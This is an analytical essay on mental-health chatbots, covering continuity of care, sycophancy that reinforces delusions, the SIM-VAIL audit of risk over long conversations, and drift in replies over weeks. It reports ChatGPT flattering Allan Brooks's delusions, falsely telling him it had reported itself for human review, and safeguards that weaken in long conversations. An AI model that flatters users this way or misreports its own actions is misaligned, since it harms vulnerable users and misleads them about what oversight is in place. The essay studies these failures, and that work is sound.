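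A study of continuity of care among 144,045 American veterans with both mental illness and substance use disorders found that those who had regular visits for a year were 28% less likely to die over the next 12 months. But the visits could be with any type of provider, so this is evidence for staying in contact with care more than for seeing a familiar provider. A French study used an established continuity index and found death rates 13% to 16% lower with higher continuity, depending on the diagnosis. In another study of veterans, only one of three analyses of suicide favoured continuity.

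Giacco, Bird and colleagues (2018), in *The same or different psychiatrists for in- and out-patient treatment?*, followed 7,302 patients in five European countries, some of whom kept the same psychiatrist after discharge while others had to switch. According to Engström and colleagues, the study found no significant link between keeping the same psychiatrist and readmission within a year. Readmission is a crude measure, since a patient could feel abandoned without going back to hospital. Even so, the result counts against the view that a change of carer is usually dangerous.

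A change of therapist may matter much more to some patients. Steuwe, Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of therapist change after initial contact and traumatic burden on dropout*, studied 89 inpatients in Germany with features of borderline personality disorder, which often involves an intense fear of abandonment. Each had a one-hour briefing with a therapist, usually two or three months before treatment began. For organisational reasons, 47 started treatment with a different therapist. Of those, 19 (40.4%) dropped out, compared with 3 of the 42 (7.1%) who kept their therapist.

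That is a large difference after one hour together. The clinic never reassigned patients on clinical grounds, so it is less likely that the group that changed therapist had the harder cases. But the numbers are small, the clinic didn't assign patients at random, and the ward discharged half of the dropouts for their behaviour. None of the patients named the change as their reason for leaving. The clinic had also told patients that a change was likely. If the change did cause people to drop out, the warning wasn't enough to prevent it, so a notice about a chatbot update may not be enough either.

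### How far the comparison reaches a chatbot

A therapist has professional duties when treatment changes or ends. Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran (2025), in *Termination of psychotherapy*, reviewed 67 studies of how therapy ends. Cognitive behavioural therapists typically discuss the ending from the outset and space out the last sessions. Patients tend to be more satisfied and have better outcomes when the therapist initiates the ending or both sides agree on it. Therapy often doesn't end this way, and in one of the studies 93% of social work students had encountered a forced ending. But the profession has an idea of how therapy should end, and patients can complain when it is handled badly.

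Chatbot companies have no equivalent clinical duty towards their users, and neither of California's laws requires notice before a service changes. In *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) ask developers to maintain "dependable availability and response quality". The checklist is voluntary, and Haran and colleagues say that no established standards regulate how such chatbots are developed or how they work.

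Because this duty is missing, the clinical studies offer little reason to think that a lasting tie to a chatbot is good for people. If continuity helps patients, some of the benefit probably comes from a clinician who notices that a patient has stopped sleeping and can change the treatment or call someone. Keeping the same chatbot for two years doesn't provide that. But the risk from change may be greater with a chatbot, because nobody has to prepare the user or check on them a week later.

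The therapeutic frame also applies poorly to chatbots in another respect. *Beyond the black box* argues that the frame is valuable partly because the therapist is not always available, so patients learn to tolerate absence and delay. A chatbot that answers in the same tone at 3 a.m. as at noon is consistent, but it lacks that limit. The "dependable availability" that Haran and colleagues ask for would be a fault by this standard. The daily time limits in Adam's Law are closer to a therapeutic frame than a steady personality is.

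Keeman and Keeman instead compare an inconsistent model to inconsistent caregiving, which attachment theory links to anxious attachment. The comparison assumes that a user depends on a chatbot somewhat as a child depends on a parent. That could be true of a lonely teenager who talks to one companion for hours every night, but it is a strange way to describe someone who mentions a panic attack while asking for help with a cover letter.

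The clinical research makes it plausible that an unexplained change hurts some people, particularly those who already fear abandonment, but it cannot show how many chatbot users are vulnerable in this way. That evidence has to come from users themselves, some of whom have described grief after an update.

### What the strongest version asks for

Nothing in the clinical research favours identical wording. *Psychotherapy with Suicidal Patients* describes how therapists may go beyond the usual frame to keep their connection with someone in crisis, such as by adding sessions or offering phone or text support between sessions. *Adapting an Outpatient Psychiatric Clinic to Telehealth During the COVID-19 Pandemic* advises clinicians working remotely to set the frame in words, "though not rigidly".

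The most defensible demand is therefore for consistency in the kinds of reply a chatbot gives and the aims behind them. Chu and colleagues want developers to train chatbots to keep following up with vulnerable users. They also want auditors to examine how a chatbot tends to respond in a given situation to different groups of users, and to track this over time, because "week-1 averages can mask week-4 disengagement".

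One way to turn this into a test is to choose, for each situation s, a set P(s) of protective kinds of reply. For internal distress, it might contain follow-up questions and attempts to involve another person. The company would then have to keep their total probability above a floor, f(s):

Σ π(a|s) ≥ f(s), summing over every a in P(s)

The chatbot would have to meet the minimum standard for each group of users, in each week of use and after each update. Its wording could vary, and the company could still improve it beyond the minimum, but it would fail the test if its protective replies fell below that standard.

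Someone still has to decide which replies are protective, and that depends on the situation. A follow-up question may help a man who feels worthless, but it could waste time if he is about to hurt himself. A chatbot could also meet the floor with shallow or badly timed questions, because the test counts kinds of reply and can't measure aims directly. So clinicians would also have to read samples of whole conversations.

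Such a floor is a kind of content limit that applies to a chatbot's behaviour over many conversations instead of to a single reply. ChatGPT did at one point urge Sophie Rottenberg to see a therapist or counsellor. To apply the floor, testers would simulate months of disclosures like hers, count how often the chatbot tried to bring in another person, and check whether it was still trying in the fifth month.

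## The case that consistency can entrench harm

A floor on protective replies only helps if someone has chosen the right replies. If they chose badly, the floor would hold a harmful habit in place for months. Critics of behavioural consistency have four main objections: a chatbot can be consistently bad, steady comfort can prolong an illness, different people may need different treatment, and trust in a predictable system can make it harder to correct.

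### Always 4 out of 10

Suppose System C scores 4 out of 10 on every reply to someone in distress, while System D scores 7 half the time and 9 the other half. C's standard deviation is 0 and D's is 1, so C ranks first on run-to-run consistency, even though D's worst reply scores 3 points higher than any of C's.

Making a chatbot more consistent can make its answers worse. In *How Can Chatbots Be Made Safe for Psychiatric Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed a software engineer, Justin Angel, who described getting steadier answers by asking the chatbot the same question three times and keeping the most common answer. Suppose each answer is either good or bad, the three are independent, and p is the chance that any one is good. The chance that at least two are good is 3p² − 2p³, so voting makes whichever kind of answer is already more likely even more so. If p is 0.9, voting raises the share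 of good answers to 97%. If p is 0.4, voting lowers it to 35%, and if p is 0.1, to about 3%.

Consistency can also remove exceptions that happen to help the user. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a deluded man's belief 90% of the time and questions it the other 10%. If he brings it up twenty times, there is an 88% chance that the chatbot will question it at least once. If the company makes the chatbot always respond in its usual way, it will never question the belief.

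Supporters of consistency can answer that they don't want it on its own. Keeman and Keeman compared a steady score of 8 with a varying score that averages 8, not with a steady 4. A minimum score of 6 would reject C, and variance would then only help to choose between systems that are already good enough. This is a good answer, but it means that variance is a poor measure to publish alone. In SIM-VAIL, a test with simulated vulnerable users, some models were uniformly safe and others uniformly concerning, and variance alone would not tell them apart. Predictability can also make a chatbot less useful. Clinicians wrote all the conversation options for Woebot, an older therapy chatbot, and Angel says its predictable scripts made it safe, but also clunky and of limited clinical benefit.

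### Reassurance that keeps a fear alive

A minimum score does not help if testers give high marks to a reply that maintains the illness. They could easily do this with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), because the harmful reply is kind.

Suppose a woman with OCD drives home and suddenly fears that she hit a cyclist. She asks a chatbot whether she would have noticed, and it gently tells her that she almost certainly would have. She feels better for an hour, then wonders whether she described the road properly. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, reassurance makes the feared event seem less threatening and less likely, and passes some of the responsibility to whoever gives it. But the relief is temporary, and in the long term reassurance stops people from finding out that what they fear doesn't happen.

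*A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* explains repeated reassurance-seeking as negative reinforcement. Asking relieves an unpleasant feeling, so the person becomes more likely to ask again. Many people then doubt whether the reassurance was sincere or any good, and ask again. This strains their relationships and worsens the feedback they get.

The woman's husband might sigh the fifth time she asks, which would hurt her but also limit how much reassurance she could get. A chatbot can answer her at any hour, and as kindly the fifteenth time as the first.

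How much harm this does is uncertain. The clinical research is about reassurance from other people rather than chatbots, and some of the evidence is only correlational. In one study, people with OCD who sought reassurance had more severe obsessions than those who didn't, but the severe obsessions may have led them to seek it.

A defender of steady warmth can reply that warmth differs from reassurance. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* distinguishes seeking support from excessive reassurance seeking, which patients with either condition found hard to resist and time-consuming. A chatbot could stay as warm as before while telling the woman that the doubt sounds exhausting, declining to go over the drive again, and asking how she might get through the evening without an answer.

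To do that, though, the chatbot needs a record of the earlier fourteen questions and has to treat the fifteenth differently from the first, for which an ordinary answer was appropriate. Under Adam's Law, memory is off by default for children, so a boy who asks the same question every night in a new chat might get fresh reassurance each time.

### Agreement that feeds a delusion

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for delusions. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

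The loop might start with a man who suspects that his colleagues are excluding him. Chatbots learn partly from human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbot agrees with him. He gives extra weight to evidence that fits what he already believes, and the chatbot's agreement seems to come from a knowledgeable outsider. His next message is more certain, and because the chatbot bases its replies on the conversation so far, its next reply is more certain too.

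Dohnány and colleagues tested this idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker with some degree of paranoia whose team hadn't invited them to lunch. Another played the chatbot, with instructions that ranged from reinforcing paranoia to being inquisitive. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid one from the user, with a coefficient of 0.374. The coefficient from user to chatbot was 0.450.

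Multiplying the two gives about 0.17, so a rise in the user's paranoia would return from the chatbot at about a sixth of its size and, without anything else, would die away. For paranoia to keep rising, each side must also retain much of its earlier suspicion, or something else must keep raising it. The experiment shows that each side can influence the other's paranoia, but the researchers had told some of the chatbots to be paranoid, and no human took part. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

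*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with *folie à deux* because, in the classic account, a person with a psychotic illness passes delusions to someone without one, and a chatbot has no illness to pass on. The paper also notes that the diagnosis is unknown in most of the reported cases. Sakata, a clinician who described 12 patients in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, thinks people are already vulnerable when they start using AI, which then makes their psychosis more severe. If he is right, "AI psychosis" is a misleading name, but the case against consistency still holds, because a chatbot that prolongs an illness does harm even if it didn't cause the illness.

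Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of thousands of patient health records that found instances of chatbots reinforcing false beliefs. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* reports that chat logs from 19 people suggest the user and the chatbot both reinforce the user's delusions. Neither result shows how common the problem is.

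It is unclear whether a chatbot in this loop is behaving consistently. It might be 90% likely to agree with the user's beliefs in both the first week and the third, but by the third week those beliefs have become much stranger. An auditor who counted only how often the chatbot gave each kind of reply would find no drift.

A supporter of consistency can argue that this chatbot isn't consistent enough. If it held to its own assessment of the evidence, it wouldn't agree with the man as he moves from a missed lunch to a conspiracy. Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots reverse their positions too readily when users challenge them. This reply seems right, but it redefines consistency as a stable view of the facts. That would protect the man, but his chatbot may have to disagree with him more often to maintain it.

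### Allan Brooks and a month of agreement

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. It told him he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to report them to the US National Security Agency. It also treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

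Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs* that Brooks went without food and sleep to keep talking to ChatGPT, and that he emailed safety officials across North America. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the conversation lasted 300 hours and his paranoia around three weeks. If the 300 hours fell within three weeks to a month, he averaged 10 to 14 hours a day talking to ChatGPT.

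Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years and did safety research there, analysed more than a million words of transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes nearly a month of encouragement. Brooks's case did not involve a familiar chatbot suddenly turning cold.

Adler also ran the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released in research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness".

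Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* cites an analysis of 391,000 messages from users with poor outcomes, in which more than 70% of messages contained sycophancy. That rate needs a comparison, because it doesn't show how much sycophancy other users get. The same source mentions a finding that deployed models affirm users about 50% more often than humans do, so a classifier might also find a lot of agreement in conversations that end well.

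The 85% figure also suggests that occasional lapses in flattery aren't much of a safeguard. If up to 15% of ChatGPT's messages fell short of unwavering agreement, Brooks must have received many of them over 300 hours, and they didn't end his delusion, though most were probably not real challenges.

Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped Brooks get out of his delusion. But Gemini isn't reliably sceptical. In a test described in a McGill University article, researchers presented it with subtle delusions, and it wished the supposed user "profound clarity" in spreading their message to the world. It may have helped Brooks because it assessed his theory without a month of enthusiastic conversation beforehand.

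When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT claimed that it had, and that the conversation was "marked for human review". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do this. Even then the chatbot was telling Brooks what he wanted to hear. When he wrote to OpenAI's support staff about serious psychological harm, they explained in their first personal reply how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

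OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks during long sessions. Adler also suggests nudging users to end long chats and start new ones. This deliberate break in continuity would stop the earlier conversation from sustaining the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe, unless the chatbot's memory carried the same beliefs into the new chat.

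In a more recent lawsuit with similar allegations, Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT led him to believe he was Jesus and later to attempt suicide. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that, in his logs, ChatGPT kept telling him he was Jesus even after he said he worried he was delusional. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT had an unusually clear chance to change its responses.

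A strict limit on unsupported claims could have blocked some of what ChatGPT told Brooks. But he needed a chatbot that kept questioning his theory as he became surer of it, because one sceptical reply in the first week would have been easy to forget by the third week.

### Different users, the same aim

Dohnány and colleagues give several reasons to think that vulnerable users have different vulnerabilities. People with psychosis may form confident beliefs from very little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and so lose practice with humans. The same warm reply could comfort one person and make another worse, so a company may not be able to find one way of responding that is best for all of them.

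The usual answer is to keep the chatbot's aims fixed and let its replies adapt. In the table, the aim is always to help the user cope and stay in touch with reality and other people. The replies in the last column are illustrations, not clinical advice.

| User | Risk from steady warmth and agreement | Reply that might serve the aim |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with OCD asking the same question for the tenth time | Relief makes her more likely to ask again | Acknowledge the distress and decline to answer again |
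| A man with early psychosis who thinks his neighbours are sending him signals | He treats agreement as outside confirmation | Ask about other explanations and encourage him to see a clinician |
| A socially anxious student who has stopped going out | The chatbot replaces friends | Help plan a short meeting with one person |
| A widower who wants to talk about his wife | Probably small at first | Listen, and ask who else knew her |

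In the notation used earlier, the policy would become π(a|s,u), where u is the type of user. Dohnány and colleagues similarly call for guardrails that adjust to detected signs of vulnerability. But u is often unknown. The student and the man with early psychosis might both begin by saying that people stare at them on the bus.

A fixed aim may also be too loose to test. Almost any transcript can be made to fit an aim like "support the user's wellbeing". The company can say that the chatbot was building trust when it comforted someone and setting a boundary when it refused to.

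It is possible to write a stricter version. Dohnány and colleagues measured amplification by subtracting the first paranoia rating in a conversation from the last. Testers could turn this into a pass mark. Let b be the strength of a simulated user's false belief. The chatbot would pass if, for every type of user u:

average of (b at the end − b at the start) ≤ 0

No group of users should become more convinced of something false by talking to the chatbot. The chatbot could ask questions of one user and disagree openly with another, as long as neither became more deluded on average. The test should also include people whose suspicions are correct, because sometimes a team really is leaving someone out. Otherwise a chatbot could pass by talking all users out of their suspicions, whether or not they were true.

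To test how a chatbot handles OCD, testers could send it the same worried message from two simulated users, one asking for the first time and the other for the fifteenth time that evening. A chatbot that reassured both users, or refused both, would fail the test because it behaved too consistently.

Software can already check a conversation against an aim such as avoiding parasocial bonds, in which the user forms a one-sided emotional attachment. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a feasibility study in which a language model evaluated an ongoing conversation at each turn, using all the preceding dialogue, and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether it had become parasocial.

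AI companies can set the standards by which their own models are judged. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for measuring its models against the company's own "desired behavior" without clarifying the standards behind it. OpenAI also warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones. A company that sets its own standard can report steady progress even as that standard changes.

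Asking the chatbot about its aims wouldn't settle the matter either. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that ChatGPT can explain why it is wrong to encourage a user's delusions and still encourage them.

"Consistent aims" can be a real standard, but only if someone, preferably from outside the company, writes down in advance which conversations would fail it.

### When trust becomes a reason not to change

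The last objection is that consistency can make a chatbot's faults harder to fix. A chatbot that responds the same way every evening is easy to trust, and some users come to depend on it. If the company then finds a fault, those users have a strong reason to oppose the repair. For example, users campaigned to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI wanted to retire it.

Help Net Security reports that people become emotionally invested in responsive, consistent systems over long sessions, and that users grieve when companion apps change. Attachment also seems to be common among people whom chatbots have harmed. Stanford researchers studied 19 users who had been through delusional spirals. All 19 expressed platonic affinity for the chatbot and treated it as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest. Many of these users may be the least willing to accept a different chatbot, even though they need one most.

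Waiting to replace a harmful chatbot can increase the total harm. Suppose a chatbot's flattery does one unit of harm a week, and replacing the chatbot would cause ten units of distress today, rising by half a unit each week as users become more attached. Replacing it now causes 10 units of harm. Replacing it after 20 weeks brings the total to 40, with 20 from the flattery and 20 from the replacement. These numbers are invented, but the total rises with delay whenever the harm continues and attachment deepens.

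The calculation leaves out two things. A delay of a few weeks might be worthwhile if the company used it to prepare people, which could reduce the distress. And if a sudden change put even a few users at risk of suicide, nobody should offset their deaths against milder harm to others.

Predictability may not be the cause of the harm. Woebot was about as predictable as a chatbot can be, and Angel says more fluent systems made it obsolete. Dohnány and colleagues list sycophancy, human-like features and attempts to keep the user talking among the behaviours that encourage people to bond with chatbots. A consistent chatbot could avoid all three.

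In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. The fault was in the behaviour OpenAI had trained. If it had trained the model to ask questions and bring other people in, users might still have grown attached, but there would have been much less reason to take the model away.

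On this view, most of the objection is about choosing the wrong behaviour to keep. But some of it counts against consistency itself, because companies don't know beforehand which behaviours are wrong. Dohnány and colleagues argue that nobody can test a chatbot on everything people might say to it, so new failures will appear after release. By then, users may have relied on the faulty behaviour for months. The more consistently the company has maintained that behaviour, the more correcting it will hurt those users.

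Because consistency can entrench harm, a company has reason to be careful about what it promises to keep. It could commit to a minimum standard of care and tell users from the first conversation that the chatbot's tone and personality may change. A lonely man might still grieve if his chatbot stopped flattering him, but the company would not have promised him that the flattery would continue.

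## How chatbot behaviour changes over long conversations and repeated use

A company that promises a minimum standard of care has to meet it in the two-hundredth message as well as the first. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give someone a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

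A content limit can therefore fail because the chatbot's behaviour drifts during a long conversation, as well as after an update. OpenAI didn't say how often this drift happens or how long a conversation has to be before it does. The company has since reported much better results in long simulated conversations about self-harm, but it ran those tests itself.

### Two reasons replies can get worse

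When a chatbot gives more harmful replies late in a conversation than early on, its response policy may have changed. Or the policy may be the same while the user's messages become more extreme, as in the delusional loop described earlier. Let P_t(s) be the share of messages at turn t that are of kind s, and π_t(harmful|s) the probability that the chatbot answers such a message harmfully. Then:

share of harmful replies at turn t = Σ P_t(s) × π_t(harmful|s), summing over every s

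Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 5% of mild messages and 40% of extreme ones, however long the conversation has lasted. If 10% of messages are extreme at turn 1 and 60% are extreme at turn 8, the share of harmful replies rises from 8.5% to 26%, even though the chatbot is no more likely to respond harmfully to either type of message.

The harm to the user may be the same whether or not a long conversation changes how a chatbot responds to a given message, but the two cases need different tests. If its responses don't change, testers can find the problem in seconds by sending extreme messages in new chats, whereas only long conversations will reveal a change. Earlier work cited in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect such changes. In that work, models slipped out of a character set by their system prompt within a few turns, because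 they paid less attention to the prompt as the conversation grew.

### How SIM-VAIL works

Veith Weilnhammer of University College London and colleagues built SIM-VAIL to track risk turn by turn, and describe it in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that seem supportive strengthen whatever makes the user vulnerable.

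A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, plays the user. It takes on one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. It also has one of six intents:

- getting the chatbot to agree with a belief
- getting permission for something risky
- getting reassurance that makes it easier to avoid a problem
- forming a close bond with the chatbot
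- hearing that nothing is really wrong
- having their suffering or extreme state admired

Each of the 30 simulated users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. One of these users has depression and gradually tries to make the chatbot their main emotional support, hinting that nobody else listens and asking whether they can always come back. The researchers told the simulated users to provoke unsafe replies, but not to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A filter that looks only for dangerous instructions would therefore have found little to block.

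Conversations lasted at most ten turns, where a turn is one message and one reply, and the median was eight. A conversation ended early if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each whole conversation for concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn separately.

### What happened over ten turns

Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis and more gradually with the other three vulnerabilities. It also rose earlier and more sharply when the user wanted a close bond or admiration for their condition.

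A clustering algorithm sorted the conversations into four groups by how risk changed over time. In the first group, risk stayed low throughout. In the second it climbed gradually, and in the third it jumped soon after the first turn and stayed high. In the fourth it rose and then fell, which is another case where inconsistency can help a user. The groups overlap quite a lot, scoring 0.32 on a standard measure of separation where 1 is perfect.

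Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest chatbot, with an average score of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest average, and Weilnhammer and colleagues describe Grok 3, Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 as broadly concerning for all the kinds of user tested. However, the two Grok models performed much like the others when the user had OCD and far worse when the user had mania. The remaining five, including GPT-5, varied more with the user, so someone who tested them with only one kind of user could easily misjudge them.

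Newer versions generally scored lower for risk than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. A rule that kept old behaviour would therefore often have kept the riskier version, but users can't assume that every update makes a chatbot safer.

### Changing one message

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether one better reply could change the course of a conversation. They found 518 conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 and at least one more turn followed. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the first such reply to be safer, then let the simulated user and the chatbot continue from there. For comparison, they continued each conversation from the original reply.

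The *Peer Review File* for the study gives the size of the effect at each later turn, on the same scale of 1 to 10:

| Turns after the rewritten reply | Reduction in the concerning score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.42 |

The effect is modest and would lower a reply's score from 7 to between 6.3 and 6.6. Still, it lasted for five turns, which is notable because the simulated user had instructions to keep pushing towards the same goal. The decline over the five turns was not statistically significant, but five turns are too few to show whether the benefit would last.

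In a second experiment, the researchers instead rewrote the user's message to make it calmer and more open to help. The chatbot's next reply became much less concerning. Relative to its variation between conversations, this effect was about four times as large as the effect that rewriting a chatbot reply had on the next reply. The result counts against a reviewer's suggestion that the chatbots might simply keep escalating whatever the user wrote.

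It also suggests that part of the rise over ten turns came from the users. If the simulated users wrote more extreme messages by turn 8, and the chatbots based their replies on the latest message, scores would have risen without any change in the chatbots' policy. The study didn't measure how much of the rise this explains.

### Whether a check on single replies would be enough

Checking one reply at a time can apparently catch much of this kind of harm, if the check covers things like encouraging dependence as well as dangerous instructions. In data from Weilnhammer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn using only one message and the reply to it. Its average score for a conversation had a correlation of 0.87 with the score Claude Opus 4.5 gave after reading the whole conversation. This partly contradicts the researchers' argument that such harm is largely invisible to filters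 that check single replies.

The researchers suggest something similar, a classifier that detects early signs of escalation and has the reply edited before the user sees it. This would be another content limit, but it would have to work at turn 8 as well as at turn 1. A company would therefore need to test it on whole conversations.

Some harm would still get through, such as repeated reassurance that sustains an OCD fear. The researchers acknowledge that their single-turn scores can't capture how earlier messages change the meaning of a reply.

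### How far to trust the SIM-VAIL results

The simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail, so the results don't show how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use, as the University of Oxford warned in its notice about the study. But when 27 doctors rated a sample of the simulated messages, they called only 1% clearly artificial.

Ten turns is also very short. The same reviewer noted that some users in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, and the researchers agreed to describe SIM-VAIL as a short-horizon audit. We can't infer from it what happens over 300 hours, the length of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. Stopping some conversations early seems to have mattered less, since the average score rose by only 0.23 points when the researchers continued them to ten turns.

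A language model did the scoring. Its scores for single turns correlated with the doctors' at 0.49, while two doctors' ratings of the same replies correlated at 0.41. The model was therefore about as reliable as another doctor would have been. The low correlation between doctors also means that they often disagree about which replies are concerning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and scored individual turns, and it was also one of the nine chatbots tested. In a separate check, models rated their own replies 0.9 points lower on average than other models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low average for whole conversations is more trustworthy than its turn scores, because Claude Opus 4.5 judged the whole conversations. When GPT-5 was both user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9. That is still below every other chatbot's original score, but the others weren't given the same second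 test.

The researchers accessed the chatbots through the companies' developer interfaces, which left out the memory, system prompts and separate safety layers of the consumer apps. A crisis banner might have protected some users, but memory might have carried a harmful pattern into the next chat. The companies have since released newer models. The senior author works for Microsoft, which makes a competing chatbot, Copilot, and whose AI division paid for the doctors' ratings.

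### How Chu and colleagues infer a policy from real conversations

SIM-VAIL can't show what happens when the same person comes back every week. Chu and colleagues studied this with real users, analysing about 47,000 messages from both sides of the conversations. Most came from transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users, but the findings about change over time rest on 14,386 messages from a four-week study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions and had only a minimal system prompt.

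A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, assigned each user message to one of the five states and each reply to one of the seven kinds described earlier, using up to four previous messages as context. The researchers then counted how often each combination of state and reply led to each possible next state.

The next step was inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds the behaviour that earns it. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and finds the reward that would best explain it. From that reward, the researchers calculated Q(s,a), the value expected over the rest of the conversation if the chatbot gives reply a in state s. The policy follows from it:

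π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b), summing over every kind of reply b

If Q is 0.7 higher for a follow-up question than for advice, the chatbot is about twice as likely to ask the question as to give advice, because e^0.7 is about 2.

The inferred reward summarises how GPT-4.1 behaved, not what OpenAI trained it to do. When there are many messages, the method gives nearly the same answer as counting replies. It is more useful in rare situations, where counting would give zero probability to a reply that the chatbot sometimes makes.

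Finally, the researchers estimated a separate policy for each week and fitted a line through the four values. They repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the conversations to see how much the slopes depended on chance.

### Fewer questions after four weeks

The table shows the weekly change in the probability of each kind of reply. The last column comes from a simpler check that used raw counts for each person. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

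| Kind of reply | User's state | Change per week, inferred policy | Change per week, raw counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | Distress with an outside cause | −0.065* | −0.093* |
| Follow-up question | Internal distress | −0.083* | −0.056 |
| Follow-up question | Seeking help | −0.023 | −0.028* |
| Boundary, pushback or referral | Internal distress | +0.037* | Not reported |

A slope of −0.083 amounts to a fall of about 25 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. A chatbot that asked a follow-up question half the time at first would end up asking one a quarter of the time. But the raw counts don't clearly confirm this result (p = 0.109), perhaps because users expressed internal distress less often. The evidence is firmer for distress with an outside cause, such as a bereavement or a bad boss, where both methods showed a significant decline.

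The increase in boundaries and referrals is based on few replies. Across all of GPT-4.1's conversations, replies in this category rose from 0.97% of messages in the first week (only 21 replies) to 2.50% in the fourth. Boundary-setting made up 55% of the increase, referrals 37%, and real pushback, such as challenging a belief, only 8%. Gemini missed about two-thirds of the replies that human annotators put in this category, so the true numbers are probably higher. A different model that labelled the conversations from scratch found a similar rise.

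Chu and colleagues also checked whether the users had changed, and detected no shift in the mix of states over the four weeks. When they held the mix at its first-week values, follow-up questions fell by 6.3 percentage points across all states, almost the same as the observed 6.2. In the notation above, the change seems to be in π rather than P. However, people may have disclosed more serious problems by the fourth week without moving to a different state, and the check would miss this.

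If OpenAI did not update GPT-4.1 during the study, the change most likely came from the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. Some of the change could be harmless. By the fourth week the chatbot may already have details of a woman's divorce in memory and so ask fewer questions, much as a friend would. But relying on that memory may also lead it not to ask what has happened since last Sunday. As in the earlier example of the counsellor, labelling replies by type can't show whether a change reflects good judgement or drift.

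### Drift in opposite directions

OpenAI describes a chatbot that follows its safety rules at first but eventually breaks them. Chu and colleagues found nearly the opposite change in GPT-4.1, which became less involved with distressed users, asking them fewer questions and referring them elsewhere more often.

Both can be true, because OpenAI was describing a single long conversation, while the median conversation in the four-week study lasted only about 15 exchanges. The risks also differ. A man who argues with a chatbot all night may eventually get an answer it should have refused to give. The woman in the earlier example, who writes every Sunday about dreading work, may only be told to see a professional.

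Companies that fix one kind of drift can make the other worse. Making a chatbot stricter as a conversation gets longer might stop it from giving in, but it could also make it withdraw sooner from people who only want to talk.

It also affects the floor on protective replies proposed earlier. If testers counted boundaries, pushback, referrals and follow-up questions together as protective, the total for internal distress would fall by 0.083 − 0.037 = 0.046 a week. The rise in referrals and boundaries would offset almost half of the fall in questions. A company that wanted its chatbot to stay engaged would need a separate floor for questions.

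### Drift away from the assistant character

A language model can play many characters, and companies train it to play a helpful assistant by default. Lu and colleagues studied how firmly models stay in that character by looking for drift inside them. They used Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, whose internal workings are open to inspection.

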